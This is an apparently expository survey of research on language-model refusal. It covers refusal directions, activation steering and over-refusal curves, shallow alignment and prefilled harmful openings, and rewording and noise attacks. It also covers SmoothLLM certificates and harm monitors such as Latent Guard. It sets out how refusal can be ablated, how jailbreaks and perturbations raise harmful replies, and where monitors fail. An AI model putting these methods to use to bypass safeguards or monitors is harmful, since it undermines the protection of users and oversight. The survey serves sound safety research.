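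The 11 directions in Gemma probably also share a component. If two directions each have a component s along a common axis and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine is s². A cosine of 0.5 then means s is about 0.71, so a push along either direction moves the activation 71% as far along the common axis as a direct push would. Joad and colleagues found further signs of a shared component using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many simpler features. Of the 1,000 features most associated with each kind of refusal, nearly 900 were the same for all 11. Some of this overlap may arise because they compared ten of the 11 kinds against benign prompts from a single pool.

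The toy model fails in one respect, because removing c would end the instructed refusals, whereas Wang and colleagues could not end them by removing five dimensions. These refusals may involve many more dimensions. But the researchers took the directions from the ends of finished replies, and those activations may reflect the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. An optimiser like the one that found the cones might also do better with five dimensions. It's hard to tell because they tested only two small models.

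In models that write out their reasoning before answering, how refusal changes with the size of a push depends partly on the text the model has already produced. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that shifting such models' activations had less effect when the written reasoning stayed fixed than when the model could rewrite it under the shift. The reasoning also influenced refusal without any shift.

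### Refusal and over-refusal at different strengths

Steering usually adds αr̂ to an activation, where α sets the strength of the push. A dose-response curve shows how often a behaviour occurs at each strength. Refusal has two such curves, one for harmful requests and one for over-refusal, which is the refusal of requests the model should answer. The table gives both curves for Gemma-2-9B, as measured by Joad and colleagues. Each cell shows the percentage of harmful requests refused, followed by over-refusal.

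| Direction computed from | α = 10 | α = 30 | α = 60 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for professional advice | 94 / 29 | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Requests for help with crime | 95 / 22 | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Harmful requests in general | 95 / 25 | 97 / 59 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
| Questions that treat the model as a person | 95 / 24 | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 | 100 / 97 |
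| Incomplete requests | 94 / 20 | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 | 98 / 88 |

Refusal of harmful requests was already close to its maximum at the weakest push, so nearly all the change was in over-refusal, which rose steeply along the three safety-related directions and more gradually along the other two. The levels of over-refusal are a poor guide to ordinary use because the researchers filled half of the benign set with requests that models had wrongly refused.

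Steering Llama-3-8B along the general safety direction had most of its effect above α = 1. Over-refusal went from 26% without steering to 31% at α = 1, and a separate run at α = 2.5 gave 100%. Refusal of harmful requests went from 44% to 58% and then 99%. Someone who tested only up to α = 1 might have concluded that the direction had little effect.

Refusal and over-refusal would rise together if a model refuses whenever a linear score, w·x, is above a threshold. Adding αd to every activation x, for any direction d, raises every score by the same amount, α(w·d), which has the same effect as lowering the threshold. The ranking of requests doesn't change, so the model gets no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It misses fewer harmful requests but refuses more harmless ones. Different directions produce this same tradeoff, but how fast it changes with α depends on w·d, which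 is roughly what the table shows.

A purely linear score can't fully explain refusal. On XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming wording, models refused more harmful requests with the directions optimised by Wollschläger and colleagues than with the difference-in-means vector, at the same level of over-refusal.

A gradual curve could also come from individual replies that switch abruptly, because the curve shows how many requests are refused at each strength. Between α = 10 and α = 30, the general safety direction raised over-refusal in Gemma by 34 percentage points on 100 benign requests. At least 34 replies therefore changed from answers to refusals, and any of them could have changed abruptly.

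### Why the curve is S-shaped

The probability of a refusal can change smoothly even for a single request. Suppose only two next tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. The model computes a score for each and turns the difference z between the scores into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If steering at the last layer changes z in proportion to α, so that z = z₀ + kα, then

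p(refusal) = ½ [1 + tanh((z₀ + kα)/2)]

The tanh function is S-shaped, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. With z₀ = −6 and k = 1, the probability of refusal is 0.2% at α = 0, 2% at 2, 12% at 4, 50% at 6, 88% at 8 and 98% at 10.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved a more general version for a simplified language model. In their setting a concept is a set C of tokens, |C| is the number of tokens in it, and steering uses a difference-in-means vector. The average probability of the concept's tokens changes by

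Δp(C) = (1 / 2|C|) · [tanh((ν(α) + c₁)/2) − c₂]

where c₁ and c₂ are constants, and ν, a function of the strength, depends on the prompt. For the concept that the vector targets, this change always increases with α.

Most individual tokens in the target concept become more likely at first, then less likely as a few others come to dominate. The count of a particular refusal phrase could therefore fall while refusal as a whole is still rising.

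The proof relies on strong assumptions, including that every token belongs to exactly one concept and that the model has learned its training data perfectly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also tested eleven real language models and found mostly S-shaped curves, but they steered towards traits and topics, such as joy, evil and mathematics, and did not test refusal. The steep middle and flat top in Gemma, and the slow start in Llama, look like parts of an S, but four or five steering strengths per direction are too few to tell an S from similar curves.

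### Very strong pushes

According to the same theory, the drop in the quality of a model's predictions grows with the square of α when α is small, so doubling a small push quadruples the drop. At very large α, the added vector outweighs everything else in the activation, and the output no longer depends on the prompt.

Refusal rates become hard to interpret at high steering strengths. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) steered two small Qwen3 models towards refusal. Refusal of unsafe requests peaked at a strength of 0.3 to 0.5, on that paper's own scale, and then fell almost to zero. The paper attributes the fall to a breakdown in the models' reasoning, though the refusal rate alone would suggest a return to compliance.

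The scoring method can also make results harder to interpret. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compared a scorer that searches for phrases such as "I cannot" with an independent judge. The two agreed on 60% of replies at a steering strength of 10, but on only half at 20, because the output had turned into repetitive text with no refusal phrases. Counting such text as compliance would make the model seem more dangerous than it is.

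In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) fitted curved surfaces to the activations of small models and found that the shortest path along the surface was often considerably longer than the straight line between the same two points. If the activations that real text produces do lie on such a surface, a long straight push moves activations off it, which may be a further problem with straight pushes. Their experiments concerned traits such as power-seeking, so how much this affects refusal is unknown.

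### A smooth curve can be close to failure

The function in the example with z₀ = −6 is very smooth. Its steepest slope is k/4, so its Lipschitz constant is 0.25. But a small constant doesn't guarantee a large distance to the threshold. At α = 0 the probability is near 0, which is about 0.5 below the 50% threshold. Dividing that margin by 0.25 guarantees that the decision holds for pushes of up to about 2, while the actual crossing is at 6.

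Whether 6 is far depends on how far activations move in practice. One reference point is the length of r, which is the distance between the average harmful and the average harmless activation. Arditi and colleagues caused refusals with a push of exactly that length, and an ordinary change of subject can move an activation about as far. In the opposite direction, Jiang and colleagues used 6% shifts to move Qwen2.5-7B from refusal to compliance on some requests. Neither figure depends on whether the curve has a sharp corner anywhere.

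The distance also depends on the setting. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) measured complete dose-response curves in six models, once in ordinary chat and once with the model acting as an agent that used tools over several turns. Pinto then estimated each curve's midpoint, where steering reaches half of its full effect. Each model has its own scale of steering strength, so midpoints are comparable only within the same model.

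In Qwen2.5-7B, the midpoint for causing refusal fell from 33.0 in chat to 20.6 in the agent setting. The midpoint for suppressing refusal fell from 17.0 to 6.2, so suppression took a push about a third as strong. In Llama-3.1-8B, the midpoint for causing refusal rose from 4.8 to 5.9. Only the chat prompt contained an instruction encouraging compliance. That might explain why Qwen took more steering to refuse in chat, but it would also make refusal easier to suppress there, and Pinto found that it was harder.

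Pinto also shows how an artefact at high steering strength can distort a fitted midpoint. In one agent test with OLMo-2-7B, the measured effect rose to 0.995 at a strength of 30, then fell to about zero at 43, after the output became incoherent. A curve fitted to all the points put the midpoint at 37, even though steering had almost its full effect at 30. Pinto excluded this case from the main results.

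Experimenters with access to a model's activations made all these pushes, and prompts can't reproduce most steered activations exactly. But prompts can move activations along the same directions and produce at least some of the movement that ends refusal. Arditi and colleagues studied one jailbreak in Qwen 1.8B, a string of text added after a harmful request. The string lowered the component along the refusal direction almost to the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. Wollschläger and colleagues found text with a similar effect on one of their independent directions.

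### What a change in refusal leaves alone

Refusal can change a great deal while a model's knowledge stays nearly the same. After Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama-3 70B, its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, was 79.8%, down from 79.9%. Its score on grade-school math problems fell by 0.4 points. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, where scores fell by 1 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each of the five families. This may be because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

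*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) ran a more direct test with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and computer security. Removing the refusal direction made models less likely to refuse when they had to answer in their own words, but it hardly changed the probability they gave to the correct letter in the multiple-choice version. The models could already pick out the right answers, and the intervention affected only whether they would write them.

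This seems to extend to much larger models. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) found that most refusal in a 320-billion-parameter model still depended on one direction, although some refusals in a few content categories persisted without it. Removing the direction caused no detectable change in capability.

Refusal rates are therefore a poor measure of how much harm a model could do. Two models at the same point on a dose-response curve can differ enormously in how much dangerous information their answers would contain if they complied. A model with no useful information about a poison is no more dangerous at 0% refusal than at 100% when asked about that poison. If a model does have detailed information, the potential for harm exists at every point on the curve, and the push changes only how likely the model is to give that information out.

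## Do small changes to a prompt produce small changes in the reply?

Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so a small change to a prompt has to mean something like a rewording that keeps the meaning, or a few altered characters. Both kinds of change can make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, or make a working jailbreak fail.

### Rewording a request

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) prepared five versions of each of 370 harmful requests: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They sent every version to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used another model to judge whether each reply gave usable harmful help. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks tokens, and they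 set it to 0 so that a model should always pick the most likely one.

On average, rewording made little difference. Only six of the 20 comparisons between the original wording and a rewording were statistically significant, and in five of those the rewording made harmful help less common. Replies to individual requests varied much more. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe reply in the original wording but harmful help in at least one rewording. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful help with 14.9% of the requests in their original wording, and with 27.8% of them in at least one of the five versions.

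Chance doesn't seem to explain this. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the original wording five times in two of the models, no safe request became unsafe, even though 98% of one model's repeated replies were worded differently. Changes of meaning don't explain much of it either. The judge found that 82% of the indirect questions and 92% to 94% of the other rewordings kept the original intent, and excluding those that didn't lowered Gemini's figure only from 27.8% to 25.9%.

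The same rewordings also turned some answers into refusals. Of 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, 6% to 18% got an answer in the original wording but a refusal in at least one rewording. These models may be sensitive to wording in general, rather than having a special weakness in their safety training. But the comparison is loose because the harmful and harmless prompts cover different topics and are not matched pairs.

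### The same prompt can get different replies

At temperatures above 0, a model can refuse a prompt once and comply with it the next time. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the 20 replies did not all get the same label ("refuse", "partial" or "comply"). At temperature 0 the figure was still 5% to 12%, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the judge that labeled the replies.

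A change of label between two replies is weak evidence that the probability of compliance has jumped. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time, a set of 20 replies to that request will include at least one compliant reply 64% of the time. Testing whether the probability jumps between prompts requires many replies to each prompt.

Instability varied by topic. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies got the same label. By this definition, 89% of the requests about copyrighted material were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. Whether reproducing a song lyric is harmful is debatable, so these models' replies seem to vary most where people would disagree about the label.

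### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

A slight change to a prompt can reverse the whole reply, partly because the reply's first few tokens largely determine the rest. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "shallow safety alignment" for cases where safety training has mainly changed those first few tokens. Llama 2 7B Chat, for example, began 96% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

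Qi and colleagues took the base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training, and made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 69% to 2%, and from 85% to 1% in the base version of Gemma 7B. Base models are trained on enough text to continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can succeed just by making such openings more likely.

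To see where training had changed the models, they compared the safety-trained and base versions along the same harmful answers, one token at a time. The difference between two sets of next-token probabilities, P and Q, is their KL divergence,

D = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)]

where the sum runs over every possible next token t. It is zero if the two models make identical predictions. It was much larger at the first few tokens than later on, so the safety-trained models continued a harmful answer much as the base models did once it was under way.

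The effect on the whole reply follows from how probabilities multiply:

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose the two factors are 0.001 and 0.9. Their product is 0.0009, so the model looks very safe. If a change in the prompt raises the first factor to 0.3, the product rises to 0.27, because training has left the second factor high. Measurements of Llama 2 7B Chat show the same pattern. The model normally gave almost no harmful replies to these requests, but 42% of its continuations were harmful when the reply already contained five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57% were harmful when it contained 40.

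Training can make refusal deeper. Qi and colleagues trained the model further on 256 examples of replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, mixed with ordinary harmless examples. This cut the 42% to 3% and the 57% to 5%, with only a slight loss of general helpfulness. It helped less against jailbreak strings found by automated search, whose success rate on the same requests fell from 37% to 18%, so shallow refusal is only part of the reason those strings work.

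These models are old, but *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, and proposes that a model assess the request before it begins to reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting the training examples in a staged order suppressed harmful tokens at positions 20 to 100 of the reply 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did.

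In a model with shallow refusal, activations still carry information about harm after the opening of a reply, but the model doesn't use it to refuse. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), harmful and harmless replies become easier to tell apart by their activations as the replies get longer, provided one inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn and reads the activations there.

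### Models that reason before they answer

Many newer models write out their reasoning before answering, which should give them a chance to correct a bad start. Their first token is also of little use for predicting whether they will refuse or comply. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that words such as "Okay" rose to the top of the predictions in the model's late layers in both cases.

Whether a model will refuse is nevertheless largely predictable from its activation at the first token of its reasoning. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained probes on this activation in four open models. The probes predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, while the token's text predicted almost nothing. The predictive signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end.

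Researchers tested how often later reasoning changes the outcome by cutting the reasoning off at various points and generating several final answers from each. If q is the share of answers that are refusals, 4q(1 − q) measures how undecided the outcome still is, from 0 when all the answers agree to 1 when they split evenly. After a fifth of the reasoning, this measure already averaged below 0.2, which is roughly the value for a 95-to-5 split. Switching the reasoning off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts.

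Some of this is harmless because, as Ri and colleagues acknowledge, many requests are clear enough to need no deliberation. But it suggests that reasoning, at least in these models, does little to smooth out the effect of a small change in the prompt. If the change alters the activation at the end of the prompt enough, most of the reasoning that follows will reflect the altered activation.

### Brittle jailbreaks and SmoothLLM

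Jailbreaks can be just as sensitive. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) studied strings that were found by automated search and added to harmful requests. The strings worked 98% of the time on Vicuna, an early open chat model, and 51% on Llama 2. Randomly changing a tenth of the characters in the string could cut the success rate to below 1%.

SmoothLLM defends against jailbreaks that stop working when a few characters change. It makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. A judge labels each reply as harmful or not, and SmoothLLM returns one of the replies with the majority label. The defence relies on the changes breaking the jailbreak while leaving the harmful request clear enough for the model to recognise and refuse.

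With more than six copies, the success rate of these strings fell below 1% on both models. SmoothLLM was less effective against jailbreaks that reword the request, and only halved their success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, it also lowered Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 76.7% to 70.3%. Every prompt requires one run of the model for each copy.

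The certificate rests on an assumption that Robey and colleagues call k-instability: the jailbreak fails if at least k characters of the string change, and works otherwise. From k and the number of characters that the defence changes, one can calculate s, the chance that the jailbreak fails on a single copy. For an even number of copies, the defence succeeds if the jailbreak fails on at least half of them, which has probability

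Σ C(N, t) · sᵗ · (1 − s)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

Voting over randomly altered copies of a prompt guarantees very little without an assumption about the jailbreak. Take two prompts that differ in one character, and suppose the defence replaces a random 10% of the characters in each copy. This erases the difference in only 10% of cases. In the other 90%, the model could in principle behave completely differently on the two prompts, so its average behaviour can differ by up to 0.9. If the prompts differ in 100 characters and the defence replaces only 24, some difference always remains, and the bound allows any gap in average behaviour. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports a certified accuracy of 4.2% for SmoothLLM and an average certified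 radius of about two tokens.

### A floor instead of a drop to zero

In November 2025, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested k-instability by changing more and more characters in jailbreaks for Llama 2 and Vicuna. Success did not drop to zero at any particular k. It decayed exponentially towards a floor. For the automated strings on Llama 2, with randomly placed changes, they fitted

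success rate after k changes = 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

This gives 31% with no changes, 15% after two, 4.4% after six and 2.0% after ten, levelling off at 1.3%.

One would expect an exponential if a string depends on a few critical characters and each change has the same independent chance of hitting one. The fitted rate of 0.376 corresponds to a chance of about 31% per change. The floor represents jailbreaks that still work after many changes.

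Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore relax the assumption. A string is (k, ε)-unstable if, once at least k of its characters have changed, the jailbreak works with probability at most ε. Setting ε = 0 makes every change of k or more characters fatal, as in the original assumption. If X is the number of characters that the defence happens to change within the string, then

s ≥ (1 − ε) · P(X ≥ k)

This counts every copy with fewer than k changes as a success for the attacker, so the true s is usually higher.

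The worked case has a prompt of 240 characters, 100 of them in the jailbreak string, and a defence that changes 24 characters per copy. It uses ε = 0.05, and the fitted curve first falls below 5% at k = 6. On average, 10 of the 24 changes land in the string, and the probability that at least six do is 0.978. Therefore s is at least 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.929. With N = 10 copies, the jailbreak has to work on six or more to win the vote, and the probability of that is at most about 0.00002. The defence therefore succeeds at least 99.998% of the time, well above the 95% target.

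That figure is unreliable because the definition applies to a single string, while the fitted curve averages over many. Suppose 5% of strings still work after any number of changes and the other 95% always fail after six. The average success rate after six changes is still 5%, but the vote can't stop the robust strings, however many copies it uses. The defence then fails about 5% of the time instead of 0.002%. Such a mixture would produce a floor in the average, so an operator would need to measure ε separately for each string.

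The evidence is also narrow. Both models have 7 billion parameters and date from 2023, and the certificate assumes that attackers don't adapt to the defence. Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack and found it no stronger than the ordinary one, but they had to optimise it against a stand-in for SmoothLLM.

Rewording is harder to cover than character noise. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that the success of reworded jailbreaks decays more slowly and to a higher floor, since a few typing errors seldom change what a sentence means. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) examined fluent jailbreaks on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. These jailbreaks depend on the whole text, so there is no short string to damage. If breaking one takes more changes than the defence makes, P(X ≥ k) and the bound on s are both zero. The certificate then guarantees nothing,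 although the model may still refuse. In one of the paper's case studies, the character noise made jailbreaks succeed more often. Certificates in activation space avoid counting characters but need other assumptions.

### Equally small changes, unequal effects

Noise can thus disable a jailbreak or turn a refusal into compliance. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) offers a statistical explanation of why random changes of the same small size have such different effects. Most of the experiments added random noise to the vectors that represent the user's tokens at the model's input. The overall length of this noise vector is almost the same every time. It typically varies by about 0.4% for a 15-token request to a model that uses 2,048 numbers per token.

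For one request and one perturbation, the proposed probability of a harmful reply is

p = min(1, e^(−α − η/T))

Here α is the resistance of the request itself, η is an extra resistance that depends on the perturbation, and T is the temperature. Across perturbations, η follows an exponential distribution, so the chance that it exceeds a value x is e^(−βx), where β depends on the request. The form comes from physics, where it describes particles escaping over energy barriers.

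Suppose α = 3 and T = 1. A perturbation with η = 0.5 gives a harmful reply with probability e^(−3.5), or 3.0%. One with η = 3 does so with probability e^(−6), or 0.25%, about a twelfth as often. If β = 1, about 39% of perturbations have η below 0.5 and 5% have η above 3. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the two probabilities to 1.8% and 0.012%. The ratio between them grows from about 12 to about 150 because T divides only η.

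Biroli tested this mainly on two Qwen2.5 models, using 400 harmful requests, 100 perturbations of each request and 300 replies to each perturbation. Five numbers per model, describing how α and β vary across requests, reproduced the measured success rates with an average error of 3.6 percentage points. Fitting each request separately took 800 numbers and reduced the error only to 3.4 points.

The direction of the noise mattered far more than its exact size. In Qwen2.5-3B, changing the noise by less than 2% of its length, in a direction calculated from the model's activations, raised the share of replies that a judge flagged as harmful from 5.6% to 16.4%. The opposite change lowered it to 2.2%, and random changes made almost no difference. On requests not used to fit it, a linear readout of the activation at the end of the prompt explained 69% of the variation in the effects of different perturbations.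 So in this model, the probability of a harmful reply varies fairly regularly with the activation, and much of the apparent irregularity is because perturbations of equal size move the activation by different amounts in the direction that affects this probability.

The success rate can also rise steeply with the overall amount of noise. In Llama-3.1-8B, the median success rate rose from 0 to 18% when the noise level increased by less than a third, from 0.013 to 0.017. By 0.04, the replies were no longer fluent.

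### From 100 perturbations to 10,000

A tester can't try every variant of a prompt, so it helps to predict from a small sample how many requests would eventually get a harmful reply. Biroli fitted the model to at most 100 perturbations per request and predicted the share of requests that would still have no harmful reply after up to 10,000 perturbations. The average error was 0.09 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.2. A competing model by Feng and colleagues was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9 on the two Qwen models.

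The two models give differently shaped curves. If each perturbation of a request has a fixed chance p of producing a harmful reply, the probability of no harmful reply after N perturbations is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls exponentially. Averaged over requests, the curve falls more slowly, because the easy requests produce harmful replies early and the hard ones remain. Earlier studies described the result as a power law, N^(−ν), with a fixed exponent ν, but Biroli found that the exponent keeps rising. In Qwen2.5-7B it went from 0.33 at 30 perturbations to 0.89 at 3,000. Ten times as many perturbations would halve the share of requests with no harmful reply at the lower exponent, and divide it by nearly eight at the higher one.

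A tester who extrapolates a power law from 100 perturbations would therefore overestimate how well the model resists further perturbations. Another group had reported that the curve eventually becomes exponential. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of test requests, since the hardest request eventually accounts for nearly all that remain.

The account covers two kinds of meaningless noise, in the input vectors and in the characters, on models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Biroli did not test paraphrases, so the fitted curve may not hold for the rewordings that Zhou and colleagues used.

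### How often the judges are wrong

All these success rates depend on how replies are judged harmful. Biroli used two automated judges on the same replies from Qwen2.5-3B. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of them as harmful, and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. In a blind audit of 500 replies, human labels confirmed only 14% of Granite's flags, 79% of HarmBench's, and 88% where both judges had flagged the reply. For the 20 hardest requests, 2 of 97 replies that only Granite had flagged were harmful, so almost all the apparent success on those requests came from Granite's errors.

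A stricter judge can miss more harmful replies. Of the harmful replies that at least one judge flagged, Granite caught 85% and HarmBench only 30%. Human labellers also found harm in 3 of 96 replies that both judges had passed. Both judges passed 3.8 million of the 4 million replies, so at that rate they would have missed about 120,000 harmful ones, compared with roughly 30,000 harmful replies among those flagged. The estimate rests on only three replies, but even the low end of its 95% interval is about 40,000.

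Biroli's curve kept its shape when the judge changed. Predictions for up to 10,000 perturbations were at least as accurate as before, whether the labels came from HarmBench or required both judges to agree. But the models' estimated resistance changed a great deal. In Qwen2.5-3B, the typical chance of success per perturbation was about 30 times lower under HarmBench than under Granite for the same replies.

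## Do models represent harmfulness separately from refusal?

Small changes in wording or activations can turn a refusal into compliance, so a monitor that depends on refusal is likely to fail when the model does. A separate internal signal of harmfulness would help if it were more stable. If a jailbreak made the model less likely to refuse but left this signal intact, a monitor that reads the signal could still block the reply. The monitor could also let through harmless requests that the model would wrongly refuse, and it could make both decisions before the model writes its first token.

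### Two token positions

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that such a signal exists. A chat model receives each request inside a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the request to mark where the reply begins. The model has processed the whole request by the request's last token (the instruction position). It computes the first token of its reply from the activation at the template's last token (the reply position).

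Zhao and colleagues recorded activations at both positions for harmful requests that a model refused and harmless requests that it answered. The activations formed two clusters, and the researchers checked which one the model's mistakes were closer to. At the instruction position, harmful requests that the model had answered were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it had refused were closer to the harmless one. At the reply position, the mistakes were closer to the cluster of requests that had received the same response, whether an answer or a refusal. This suggests that harmfulness can be read at the instruction position and refusal at the reply position.

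The difference-in-means vector at the instruction position gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.1 between this direction and the refusal direction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. But a low cosine is weak evidence for two separate concepts, because several perpendicular directions can all control refusal, and activations at two token positions may differ for reasons unrelated to harm.

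A steering test gives better evidence. Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the activations on harmless requests makes a model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which the two would have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

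They conclude that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgment of the request. However, "No" is a typical refusal word, so a push towards refusal could produce it whatever the judgment. The same push gives "No" for a request about making a bomb, which taken literally would mean that the request is harmless. In the comments on their LessWrong post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, they agree that the direction may simply elicit refusal tokens. The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing because "Certainly" is not a refusal word.

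*Harmfulness directions in OLMo* reports that harmfulness directions computed late in pretraining, before any safety training, could steer the finished chat model, though only modestly. Directions that existed this early can hardly be a product of training the model to refuse.

### Latent Guard

Latent Guard is a monitor built on the signal at the instruction position. At each layer, its builders average the activations of 100 harmful requests, which gives μ⁺, and of 100 harmless ones, which gives μ⁻. The score of a new request is the average over all layers of

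cos(h, μ⁺) − cos(h, μ⁻)

where h is the request's activation at that layer. Latent Guard flags the request if the score is zero or higher, meaning that its activations point at least as much towards the harmful average as towards the harmless one.

In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Latent Guard did about as well as Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters. It correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks of Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed the harmfulness signal. The harmfulness direction varied more between risk categories than the refusal direction did, so a monitor built from a few categories might work poorly on others.

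### Judgment and plan

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, examined these claims in 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They compared 38 readers, each of which turns the activations at one of the two positions into a harm score. They describe a reader's score for a request x as a mixture:

s(x) = a·J(x) + b·P(x) + noise

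J is the model's judgment of how harmful the request is, and P is its plan, meaning how likely it is to refuse. The weights a and b depend on the reader. A score is an independent check on the model only if it mostly reflects J. If it mostly reflects P, any wording that makes the model more likely to comply will also lower the score.

Accuracy alone can't reveal which of these a reader measures, because models refuse most plainly harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. Mishra and colleagues therefore looked at requests that one model refused and another answered. For two models A and B, let π_A be the chance that A's score ranks a request that only A refused above one that only B refused. Let π_B be the corresponding chance for B's score and B's refusals. The disagreement statistic is

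Π = π_A + π_B − 1

Suppose only A refuses requests 1 and 2, and only B refuses requests 3 and 4. Both models score the four requests 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2. If we pair each of A's refusals with each of B's, A's scores higher in three of the four pairs and B's in one, so π_A is 0.75, π_B is 0.25 and Π is 0. Any score that the two models share gives a Π of 0, because whatever raises π_A lowers π_B by the same amount. If each model's score ranks its own refusals first, Π is 1. In practice the maximum is lower. The probability that a reply opens with a refusal word is nearly a pure measure of the plan, but its Π was only 0.45 to 0.49, partly because the refusal labels are noisy.

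On 1,048 ordinary requests, Latent Guard had a Π of 0.04 at the instruction position and 0.23 at the reply position. A second test compared requests that had the same harm label and that a similar share of the other models had refused. A rise of one standard deviation in the score multiplied the odds of refusal by about 1.15 at the instruction position and 4.9 at the reply position. These results support the claim that the two positions carry different information, and extend it to 15 models. In the first 40% of layers, though, the reply position was as independent of the decision as the instruction position. If all 15 models shared part of their plan to refuse, that part would look like judgment in these tests.

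The study also found a flaw in the original evidence. Zhao and colleagues had looked for harmful requests that a model accepts by running the models without the template tokens after the request, which makes refusals much rarer. When Mishra and colleagues repeated this on 18 models, the replies mostly became incoherent instead of compliant. In Llama-3-8B, the number of "accepted" harmful requests rose from 39 to 226, but the share that the model actually complied with fell from 88% to 10%. The clustering result at the instruction position therefore relied partly on requests that the model had neither refused nor helped with.

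### Reworded requests

A score can be independent of refusal and still detect harm poorly. On new requests from the same sources as the training data, every activation reader had an AUROC of at least 0.998. The harder test used 2,248 requests reworded to suggest the wrong label. The 1,712 harmful requests included slang, misspellings, persuasive justifications and jailbreaks. The 536 harmless requests had either a jailbreak-style wrapper or a few alarming words.

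To compare monitors with refusal fairly, Mishra and colleagues set each threshold so that the monitor flagged the same share of harmless requests as the model had refused, typically 4.5%. The table gives medians over the 15 models.

| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful requests caught | Π |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | 32% | – |
| Original Latent Guard, instruction position | 0.62 | 23% | 0.05 |
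| Original Latent Guard, reply position | 0.78 | 44% | 0.42 |
| Linear probe, instruction position | 0.81 | 32% | 0.09 |
| Word-count classifier | 0.75 | 24% | 0 |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | 0.79 | 33% | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 40% | 0 |

The word-count classifier uses only the words and word pairs in the prompt, giving more weight to rarer ones, and no activations. It still ranked prompts by harmfulness more accurately than the original Latent Guard in every model. It was trained on 2,000 examples of each kind, against 100 for Latent Guard, but giving Latent Guard the same 2,000 raised its AUROC only to 0.65. At the matched false-positive rate, though, the two caught almost the same share of harmful requests.

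The linear probe did better with the same 2,000 examples, but only about as well as the sentence-embedding classifier. A sentence embedding is a vector that summarises a text, here computed by a small separate model. For most of these requests, the much larger model's activations added little to what the wording already showed. The exception was requests with persuasive framing, where the probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the classifier's, a clear advantage in all 15 models.

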